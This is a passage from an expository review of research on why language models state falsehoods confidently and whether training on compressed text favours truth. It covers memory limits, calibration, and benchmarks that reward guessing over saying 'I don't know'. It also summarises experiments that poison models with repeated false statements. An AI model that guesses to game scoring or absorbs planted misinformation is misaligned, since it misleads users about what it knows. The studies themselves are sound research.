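Pan and colleagues prove a version of this for facts whose frequencies follow a power law, meaning that the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1 divided by a fixed power of k. The best model of a given size stores only the facts above some frequency. A fact can fall below that cutoff even if the training text contains it many times.

Guo and Li tested this with 400,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They varied the wording with 50 sentence templates for each kind of information, and made some people appear far more often than others. A model with 7.2 million weights consistently gave false answers about people who appeared fewer than 508 times, however many times it went through the training data. Larger models had lower cutoffs. Guo and Li report that even the largest model, with about 253 million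 weights, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times.

The small models got the employer's city right about 7% of the time, even when their accuracy on everything else was near zero. New York made up 7% of the employers' cities, and Pan and colleagues conclude that a model without room for the individual facts gives the most common answer. That answer is like the shortest version of the bird list, which gives the rule without its exceptions.

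Pan and colleagues also trained models on real educational web pages and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Smaller models again failed on the rarer facts, while larger ones answered some of them. The researchers used each answer's popularity as a proxy for its frequency in the training text, so this evidence is rougher than that from the experiment with invented people.

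The two theories fit together fairly well. Frequency largely determines how much memory a fact gets, and Guo and Li's result describes what happens when a fact gets too little. In the extreme case, b is zero, so 2^(−b) is one and the model cannot distinguish the fact from any of the alternatives.

### Errors without a shortage of memory

An older explanation for confident falsehoods does not assume that the model has limited memory. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) argued that a model can confabulate about facts it has never seen simply because it matches the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

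Suppose a biography gives the birthday of someone the model has never read about. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates needs 8.5 bits to encode the one in the text. A model that puts 99.9% of its probability on "I don't know" and divides the rest evenly among the dates needs about 18.5 bits. Biographies usually give a date, so training to shorten the code favours the model that names one. If we ask this model to write about another person it has never read about, it will name a date, and the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

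Kalai and Vempala use a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate how often this will happen. The share of facts in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people missing from the text. We should then expect a base model (one fresh from training on text) to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. In this account, the errors are about the missing people. A model with enough memory could answer correctly about everyone who appeared once, because the number of such people is used only to estimate how many others are missing.

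With 100 million birthday statements, 20% of which concern people who appear once, the theorem's corrections bring the guaranteed error rate to about 18%, before subtracting a term for miscalibration. That term is small if the model gives high probabilities about as often as the training text justifies. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to keep it small, because if a group of statements had too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would lower the loss.

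They also relate writing true statements to recognizing them. In their test, half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors, and the model judges a statement true if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. The share of errors in the model's writing is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, again with small corrections. When no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, a model that has never seen the true ones misjudges half the statements, and nearly every birthday it writes for those people is wrong.

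The general relationship is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory and found that the coefficients varied so much between models and datasets that they used only the theory's qualitative form. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound gives no information once the training text is too large compared with the number of unseen claims, unless we also assume something about how probable those claims are. The argument also leaves out facts that follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to confabulate about those.

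Calibration explains errors in a base model, but companies train their chatbots further before release. Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation survives this stage partly because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading instructions suggested an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

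The explanations differ in what would remove the errors. If the training text mentioned every person's birthday 500 times, the statistical argument would predict almost no errors, but a model as small as the one with 7.2 million weights would still lack room for the rarer facts. Unlimited memory would remove the errors Guo and Li describe, but the model still couldn't learn a birthday missing from its training text. Changing how tests award points would remove a reward for guessing, but it wouldn't add memory or supply the missing birthdays.

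The two kinds of error may also look different. A model that has never seen a particular person's birthday should spread its probability over many dates and give different answers on different attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did. In Guo and Li's theory, by contrast, a false claim gets the same high score as a fact.

### Retrieval, more memory and abstention

Guo and Li's argument supports retrieval, in which a model looks up facts in a database or on the web. The facts then don't have to fit into its weights, and the retrieved documents can also supply facts missing from the training text.

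Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces confabulation but see two limits. When a search finds nothing conclusive, the usual tests still reward a guess. Models also make errors when no information is missing. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, although the question contained all the information needed. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

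A second reply is to give the model more capacity for facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, cited by Pan and colleagues, estimate that a language model can store up to 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. A model with Chinchilla's 70 billion weights could then hold 140 billion bits, enough for more than four billion facts at 31 bits each. But the same weights also have to store grammar, reasoning and everything else that helps to predict text. Guo and Li argue that training favors these general patterns because they lower the loss more, and that common methods of preventing overfitting also discourage memorization. In their LoRA experiments, each trainable weight stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits.

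Extra memory also has diminishing returns. Pan and colleagues estimate, from how the loss fell in their own models, that facts in educational web text follow a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5. Under their theorem, doubling the memory available for facts would reduce the loss from missing facts by only 22% to 29%.

Developers can train a model directly on the facts they care about, and Guo and Li expect this to give those facts more of the model's memory. Pan and colleagues show that it can also make the model forget other facts. They trained models on invented biographies, filling each to a different share of its capacity, then taught them about new people, mixing in 80% of the original training data to limit forgetting. The models learned the new facts perfectly. A model at half its capacity forgot almost nothing, but when the new facts came as questions and answers, accuracy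 on the old ones fell to 89.9% in a full model and 78.5% in one trained on 20% more than it could hold. When the new facts came in the same format as the old ones, accuracy fell only to 94.5% and 85.1%.

The remaining reply is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that confabulation is inevitable, because a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. They propose that tests for language models state how confident a model should be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose nine. At 90% confidence, the expected gain and loss are both 0.9 points, so answering is worthwhile only above that level. They want the most popular tests to adopt this rule, since a separate test for confabulation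 would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

Such a rule can work only if the model's confidence distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. It often should when a person is missing from the training text, because a probability spread over 365 dates is a clear sign of ignorance. (A later section covers systems that use such signs to decide when to abstain.) Guo and Li's theorem gives much less reason to expect this when the model has stored a fact with too few bits, because the false claims that remain can look exactly like the true ones.

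## When training data contain both truth and error, which does a model learn?

Training text often contains contradictions. If one web page gives a bridge's opening year as 1937 and another gives 1950, a model that predicts both pages well has to divide its probability between the two years. Advocates of compression expect the correct year to get the larger share, while critics expect the model to copy the proportions in the text.

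Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested these predictions on mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Krestnikov trained small Transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution to the problem of simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x ends in 2x + 15. For one group of models, a program put a random slip into the wrong solution, which might then end in 2x + 11. For another group, every wrong solution to a problem of this type followed the same false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5. Nothing in the text marked which solutions were correct.

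The compression argument predicts different results for the two groups. A single false rule takes about as many bits to state as the true one, so neither should have an advantage. Random slips follow no rule, so each takes extra bits to encode, and the true rule should have the advantage. In March 2026 Krestnikov reported this pattern and called the explanation the "Compression–Consistency Principle". Krestnikov later found that the measure behind the result was misleading. By the fourth version of the paper, in November 2026, Krestnikov had withdrawn several claims that still appear in copies of the first abstract.

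### Counting every possible error

The original measure was pair accuracy, the percentage of problems for which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. The largest original model, with 86 million weights, scored 87.4% when the errors were random.

A model can score this well without favouring the truth. Suppose a problem has ten equally likely wrong answers, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are right. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the right answer wins every comparison. If the errors instead follow one consistent false rule, the only wrong answer gets the other 50%, and the model's pair accuracy drops to about 50%. A model that only copies frequencies would therefore still show a large gap in pair accuracy between random and consistent errors.

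Krestnikov fixed this by listing every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced for a problem, adding up their probabilities and calculating the correct answer's share of the total. On this summed share, a model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. For random errors, the two measures give very different pictures:

| Weights in the model | Pair accuracy | Summed share |
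|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

Only the largest model favoured the truth, by 9 points rather than the 37 that pair accuracy suggested. The smaller models' low scores don't show that they favoured errors, because a model that hasn't learned the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong answers. Even with no errors in the training data, the correct answer's share on a related set of problems was only 64% for the smallest model, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

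Krestnikov also used a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. The summed share was about 50% for the smallest model, 57.6% at 12 million weights and 59.4% at 86 million. The preference therefore began at a different model size in each corpus, but was nearly the same in both at 86 million weights. A model with a newer design and 418 million weights scored 56.3% on a larger version of the second corpus.

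With the consistent false rule, the correct answer's share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%. The false solutions had a slight advantage because they were about half a token shorter on average. Shorter text tends to get a higher probability, since the model multiplies fewer numbers below one. When Krestnikov kept only problems whose two solutions had the same length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. On the second corpus it was between 49.3% and 49.9%. The models therefore showed little or no preference between the true rule and the false one.

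We would not expect an ideal compressor of this text to show even the 9-point preference for right answers over random errors. Half the solutions are right, so the shortest code gives the right answer a probability of 50%, whether the errors are random or consistent. A model that always gave it 59% would need about 1.02 bits to encode whether a solution is right, compared with 1 bit at 50%. Because the preference makes the code for the data slightly longer, compression can explain it only through the length of the model's description, L(H).

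Someone using such a model to solve problems would see a larger difference. Krestnikov had the 86-million-weight models write out solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. The models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%. Part of the gap may come from the same splitting that distorts pair accuracy, since splitting can make the right answer the most probable without raising its probability.

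### Two failed tests of the compression account

Krestnikov ran two experiments to test whether the truth does better when the false system takes more bits to describe. One assigned several false rules to problems at random. With ten rules, it takes about 3.3 extra bits per problem to specify which one applies, so the compression account predicts a clear advantage for the truth. Pair accuracy rose from about 47% with one false rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, but the summed share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The models had 3.5 million weights, too few for the fall to mean much, though the summed share did not rise as predicted.

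The other experiment varied the amount of information in a false rule by making it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the 86-million-weight models, the correct answer's share against the one error in the corpus rose steadily from 55.6% to 71.8% as the number of constants increased. Its share against all possible errors was 55.6% with one constant and between 51% and 53% with more. Krestnikov concludes that the apparent effect came from the models' inability to predict which wrong answer would appear.

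The rule with one constant is an exception that Krestnikov has not explained. Although it is a single false rule, models of all four sizes gave the correct answer more than half of the probability (55.6% to 63.0%). This result is hard for the compression account to explain, because this rule is the shortest false one and should have been the strongest competitor.

A direct measurement of compressibility did no better. Krestnikov compressed the correct and incorrect solutions with gzip and found that, across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher when the difference in compressed size was larger. In the conditions with one or more false rules, the trend reversed when Krestnikov used the summed share instead, but five data points are too few to establish this.

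Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system. Krestnikov has also withdrawn the claims that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

### Errors the model can predict

If description length doesn't explain the results, predictability might. To test this, Krestnikov built a false rule that adds a number from a fixed ten-entry table to the correct answer. The digit in a certain position in the problem determines which entry to use. If the entry for 3 is 20, every problem with a 3 in that position gets an answer that is 20 too high. A model that learns the table can predict the false answer to a problem it has never seen.

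Krestnikov then made the choice of entry harder to learn by basing it on the sum of two digits, or three. A further version used the sum of all the numbers in the problem to choose from the full list of possible errors. That rule is easy to state, but no model learned it. Every version had the same list of about 17 possible errors for the summed share, and Krestnikov tested the models on new problems, using only those whose solutions had equal lengths. The correct answer's share was:

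| Errors in the training data | 418 million weights | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Table entry chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on two or three digits, the share was about 49% at 474 million weights. When it depended on all the numbers, the share was 54.8%, about the same as for random errors. So a false rule with a short description did no better than random errors if the network couldn't learn it. Parity functions also have short descriptions but are hard for networks to learn.

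Despite the 44% figure, the models still favoured the correct answer over the false answer that the table selects. When Krestnikov compared only those two, the correct one had about 65% of the probability. The two figures imply that the 474-million-weight models gave roughly 43% to the correct answer, a quarter to the selected error and a third to errors that the rule would never produce for that problem. Krestnikov's saved data don't show whether the models shifted towards the false rule or just became less sure of the arithmetic. The training sets also contained different problems. A 413-million-weight model with an older design scored only 51.2% against random errors, so the small advantage of the truth may depend partly on the type of network.

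After training, a model therefore still gives false answers that it can predict, but it slightly favors true answers over false ones that it can't predict. Predictable errors also take less information to store, so compression may still reasonably explain this difference, but none of the experiments measured compression. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments yet.

A false system is "consistent" here if it applies the same rules everywhere, even if those rules make no mathematical sense together. In one condition, additions came out one too high and subtractions two too low, so checking a sum by subtraction would have revealed a contradiction. The smallest models still had a pair accuracy of 49%. In another condition, Krestnikov added tasks in which one calculation had to agree with another, and pair accuracy rose to 70.9% in the smallest models and 60.5% in the largest.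 Advocates of compression expect falsehoods to become harder to compress in this situation, as when a false opening date for the bridge conflicts with the toll accounts. But Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy in that condition, so the rise may again overstate the preference for truth.

### Description length as speed of learning

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, had more success with a compression account, in experiments on images. They treat a network as if it picked the candidate rule with the lowest two-part score. For N examples, a rule that takes L bits to describe and wastes d bits per example, compared with the best possible prediction, has a score of L + N × d (plus a constant that is the same for all rules). A simple rule with L₁ and d₁ should therefore give way to a more complex and accurate one with L₂ and d₂ at

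N = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂).

For example, suppose a shortcut takes 500 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while a rule takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total description until there are 7,500 examples.

Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Ink colour also predicted the answer, and was easier to learn than shape but less reliable. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. In another set-up, small watermark patterns allowed better predictions than shape but took many bits to memorize. There, more data moved the networks from shape to the watermarks, which would be useless on pictures from elsewhere. With limited data, the preference for simplicity thus led the networks to a misleading clue in the first set-up but protected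 them from one in the second. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The fit is impressive, but Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length from how quickly a network learned it when no other clue was available, so a "short" rule here is one that this kind of network learns from few examples. Their success is compatible with Krestnikov's failures because ease of learning predicted what the models would learn, even though the number of constants in a rule did not. More data also won't help if a false rule is as easy to learn as the true one and predicts the text equally well, since L and d are then the same for both and no value of N separates them.

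Errors in the questions, rather than the answers, can also cause a model to learn the wrong rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports experiments that trained Transformers on yes/no functions using inputs that contained random errors. When the function depended on only a few of the inputs, the models came close to the best possible accuracy on new data with the same kind of errors, but they had not learned the function that gives the right answers for clean inputs.

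### When one answer is more common

Krestnikov's main experiments made truth and error equally common, which is rare in real text. When the errors follow one consistent rule, models favor the more common answer. With 60% false solutions in the training data, the smallest models ranked the false answer above the correct one on 72% of problems; with 80%, they did so on 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer. These percentages are shares of problems, not probabilities the models assigned to the false answer, so a model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would rank the false answer first on every problem once false solutions were the majority.

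Random errors need a much larger majority to outweigh correct solutions. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million weights on data containing one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. A model that copied these frequencies would assign the correct answer probabilities of 50%, 33% and 20%, but the trained models assigned it 56%, 45% and 36%. With four errors per correct solution, the remaining 64% was spread over about eight possible wrong answers per problem, or 8% each on average.

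A model can learn a rule even when most of the training examples contradict it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They used about 6,400 sums and replaced up to 80% of the answers with random wrong ones. At 80%, the correct rule fits only a fifth of the training answers, but a competing rule would fit fewer than 1% by chance. Someone who knew the correct rule and the error rate could encode each answer in 6.17 bits on average instead of 6.82. That saves about 4,200 bits over the whole set, far more than it takes to state the rule.

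The network learned the rule, although it answered new sums poorly. Networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves, and Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. The trimmed network answered new sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The removed parts mostly stored the memorized errors, which had been masking the rule in the network's output.

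*Self-Improving Transformers* offers a looser parallel from ordinary addition.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) concerns models that learn longer and longer sums by training on their own answers. The researchers added artificial mistakes to this training data. Mistakes that resembled the models' own, such as digits off by one or missing near the end, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. These mistakes still fell at random places, so they were less predictable than Krestnikov's false rule. The models kept repeating the particular errors they had trained on, but often solved longer sums correctly.

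### From arithmetic to real text

Krestnikov tried to extend the results to Wikipedia by replacing names, places, dates and other details in its paragraphs. When each detail always had the same replacement, pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%, so the models did not filter out this consistent falsehood either. With random replacements, pair accuracy was about 70%, which Krestnikov first presented as the same pattern as in mathematics. But a typical paragraph contained eight replaced details, and a model that only copied frequencies would have scored close to 100%, so Krestnikov now draws no conclusion from that figure. The summed share is also uninformative, because there are so many possible replacements that even in paragraphs with only one replaced detail, an 86-million-weight model trained on unaltered text gave the right answer 5.6% of the total.

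Pretrained models behave similarly when two versions of a patternless fact are equally common. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four language models further on short biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the university they attended. When the models were asked about such a person, their confidence in an answer rose through most of their layers, then fell in the last few as probability moved to competing answers. Nothing else in the biographies favoured either version, so a better compressor would have had no basis for choosing between them.

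Real errors, however, tend to occur together, so a model that detects one false statement can better predict the next statement. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) found that two event descriptions from the same news article were both false about twice as often as if falsehoods were scattered at random. In small Transformers trained on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random, detecting whether the first was correct saves up to one bit per pair. The models first memorized the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones. After a false statement, they became less confident in the correct answer to the next question.

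Compression did produce something like a sense of truth in these experiments, and it resembles the truthful and untruthful personas that Joshi and colleagues proposed. But "true" here means the most frequent answer for a given subject, which was always the correct one because the errors were random. If one falsehood had been more common than the truth, the same signal would presumably have marked the falsehood as true.

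Repetition can also displace a fact that a model has already learned. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight models with between 0.5 and 48 billion weights on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 statements per country, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. After 500, the results were mixed, and two of the smaller models still gave the true capital the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases. The false statements came last in training, which favoured them, so these results do not show how many would be needed if they were spread through the original training text.

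The falsehood had much less effect when the models had to use it. Tian and Rizoiu asked yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and a fixed procedure picked a city from the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. The models seem to have learned the false sentence largely as a local exception, without revising everything connected with it. That is a compact way to encode a sentence that appears 1,000 times. However, the procedure also picked other wrong cities more often, and its accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points.

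Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected versions and 1 of 36 from models trained on unrelated text. Most of those answers were to questions that did not mention arson. Some of the models no longer gave the figure of 183 but still described the arrests.

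## Is the most mutually predictable set of answers the true one?

A model trained on a mixture of truth and error may still contain many of the right answers, and some researchers have tried to extract them without telling the model which answers are right. In the most direct attempt, researchers look across many questions for the set of answers that best predict one another. They hope that true answers fit together because they depend on the same facts, as the toll accounts and the photograph both fitted the bridge's true opening date.

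In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind, internal coherence maximization (ICM). They designed it for training models on tasks that people can't judge reliably, where human labels would teach the model people's mistakes.

### Labels that predict one another

ICM starts with a list of claims and labels each one true or false. A claim might be a proposed answer to a TruthfulQA question or a worked solution to a maths problem. To score a set of labels, the program hides one label at a time, shows a language model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms:

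sum over all claims i of log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims).

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels false, true, false, true all follow from one concept the model has learned, so it can easily predict any one of them from the other three. The labels true, false, false, true don't follow from such a concept, so they get a lower score.

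The easiest labels to predict are often the least informative. If 159 claims are all labeled "true", the model will predict "true" for the 160th, whatever its content. At a probability of 99%, each label takes about 0.014 bits to encode, and the whole set takes little more than 2 bits.

ICM therefore adds a consistency rule. For TruthfulQA and maths problems, two different answers to the same question can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The full score is

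α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α is a weight that Wen and colleagues set to 50 at first and sometimes reduced to 20 or 30. The rule excludes "all true" whenever two answers conflict, though as stated it would still allow someone to call every answer to a maths problem false. Its importance varied between tasks. Without it, the labels on a set of comparisons between chatbot answers almost always collapsed to a single value. On TruthfulQA this seldom happened, and the results were only moderately worse.

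A thousand claims have about 10^301 possible sets of labels, so ICM can't score them all. The search goes as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight. With none, the model has no examples of the task and does little better than chance. With random labels on every claim, the search often gets stuck.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the labels so far.
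3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the best score. A correct new label can therefore overturn an earlier mistake.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability of e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls from 10 towards 0.01 during the search.

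The last step comes from simulated annealing. At a temperature of 10, the search accepts a one-point loss about 90% of the time, which helps it leave a poor set of labels. At 0.01, it almost never accepts such a loss. The search took two to four steps per claim on average.

### Results without an answer key

Wen and colleagues trained Meta's open Llama 3.1 models on the labels that ICM produced and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. One task was to judge whether a worked solution to a school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset was right. Another was to judge which of two chatbot answers to a request from the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless.

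| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on correct labels | Trained on one person's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

Before training, the same models scored about 60%, 48% and 50%, and guessing would score about 50%. Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from a copy of the data and reran the method on it. As a second check, one of them reproduced the finding with separate code and a different model.

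Of the three tasks, GSM8K gives the clearest evidence about truth because its questions have right answers. On Alpaca, the answer key was the majority vote of four people, so ICM's advantage over a single person's labels shows that it agrees better with common opinion. On TruthfulQA, as described earlier, simple features of an answer's wording can reveal whether it is true, and labels that followed those features would also be easy to predict from one another.

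Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while the model reached 79.7% with ICM's labels and 80.5% with correct ones. The model had evidently learned something from text that human judges could not supply, and Wen and colleagues designed ICM for such cases.

The researchers also tried ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of answers, then trained a reward model on those labels to score a chatbot's answers during further training. The resulting assistant did as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, where errors are easiest to establish.

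In another test, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models always did better with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining mistakes are probably ones the model is already inclined to make, and searching for agreement among its own answers is unlikely to remove them.

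The method also can't find a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as the better poem. ICM did no better than chance at identifying it. In a shorter account of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, they add that people still have to specify the task, because the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

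### Coherence as a number of bits

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, connect this family of methods to description length. They put the questions in some order and define the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of the log-probabilities of each answer given the answers before it. By the chain rule of probability, this sum is the log-probability of the whole set. Its negative is the set's description length, so the most coherent set of answers is the most compressible one.

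Their example concerns the sauces that people put on burgers and French fries. Leaving out some very small probabilities, a model believes the following:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Other on fries | 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% |

For burgers alone, mustard has a probability of 35% and mayonnaise 30%. For fries alone, ketchup has a probability of 35% and mayonnaise 30%. But mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits to encode, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries takes 2.51, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

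Choosing the most coherent set of answers is better if we want the best chance that all of them are true, but not necessarily if we want as many true answers as possible. Suppose the model is calibrated and we have to guess one person's two sauces. Guessing mayonnaise twice has a 30% chance of being entirely right, compared with 17.5% for the less coherent pair, mustard and ketchup. But guessing mayonnaise twice gives an average of 0.6 correct answers out of two, while guessing mustard and ketchup gives 0.7.

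ICM's score is closely related to coherence, but it conditions each label on all the others, while coherence conditions each answer only on the earlier ones. Suppose 1% of people put vinegar on both foods and nobody puts it on only one. Each vinegar answer is then certain given the other, so vinegar twice has a perfect mutual predictability of zero, the same as mayonnaise twice. But vinegar twice has a description length of 6.6 bits, because coherence also counts how surprising the first answer was. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to agree when there are many questions and a few answers already provide most of the useful context.

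### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove a version of the Occam bound in which the language model supplies the code. Suppose somebody has checked N answers, chosen at random, and a set of answers takes L bits to encode. With probability at least 1 − d, the accuracy of the whole set differs from its accuracy on the checked questions by at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/d)) / 2N),

where log₂ e is about 1.44. With 10,000 checked answers and a 1% chance of failure, the margin is 10 percentage points for a set of 100 bits and 32 for a set of 1,000.

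They then consider someone who chooses the set with the highest accuracy on the checked questions after subtracting this margin. The guarantee for that set depends on how many bits the model needs to encode the true answers. With the same 10,000 checks, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is 80% if the true answers take 100 bits and 37% if they take 1,000. Above about 2,500 bits, there is no guarantee. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the model can already encode the true answers in fairly few bits.

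According to the paper's main theorem, the worst-case lower limit on accuracy is highest when the model that supplies the code has probabilities as close as possible to those of the process that generates the answers. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained language model is the best practical choice, since developers train it on the largest available sample. But the theorem holds whether or not those answers are true, so if the process is human writing, the objection about popular errors still applies.

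Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their result is limited. Maximizing a lower limit doesn't make a method the best one, because subtracting something from a valid limit gives a weaker valid limit, which a different method may maximize. A method that is best in the worst case may also do worse than others in ordinary cases, and they have not compared theirs with other ways of preventing overfitting. The theorem also requires checked answers, which ICM doesn't use. They argue separately that a pretrained model can replace the checked answers, but they present this as a conjecture.

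They also discuss the worry that the most coherent set of answers might be a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has read a lot of factual text, so a set that contradicts that text will take many bits to encode. For this to work, they say, the true set must take fewer bits than an average set drawn from the model. If it doesn't, the search may end in a set that is coherent but false.

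Even a calibrated model may fail to meet that condition, because the true set of answers should be about as probable under such a model as a typical set sampled from it. In the bird example, lists sampled from the forecasts of someone who knows only the rule take 141 bits on average, exactly as many as the true list. The most coherent list, in which every species can fly, is more accurate than a sampled list (98% compared with about 96%), but it gets every exception wrong. Maximizing coherence can therefore raise a benchmark score while removing the facts that don't fit the pattern.

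### Maximizing coherence in practice

Qiu and colleagues look for coherent answers to open questions using Gibbs sampling, a standard method that repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it given the current answers to the others. They show that debate, in which two copies of a model keep revising opposing arguments in reply to each other, is a special case of this method with two questions.

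They tested a version of the method that needs less compute on a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 100 GSM8K problems. In each of 40 rounds, the program showed the model a random quarter of its current solutions and had it solve the remaining problems again. Nobody told the model which solutions were right. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but choosing that round requires an answer key, and taking the maximum of 40 noisy scores exaggerates the gain. When the program kept 85 solutions in each round and replaced only 15, accuracy ended at 27.7%.

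A second series of runs tested the model on 200 problems that were never part of the sampling. Accuracy on these rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, so the model had not just memorized a convenient set of solutions. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with different prompting, so the improvement may come largely from getting the model to use ability it already had, which would still be useful.

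Too much optimization made the outputs worse. In early trials, the model sampled every new solution based only on the current ones, and some runs collapsed. Qiu and colleagues think the process settled on a narrow group of solutions that were highly coherent but performed poorly. They reduced the problem by sampling half of the new solutions with the original prompt. After many rounds, the text also sometimes became unnatural, even when it still scored well on benchmarks.

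In a separate experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and ran the sampler for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". A single style across all 16 answers takes fewer bits to encode than two, but it has nothing to do with how plants use light. The researchers call this example lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

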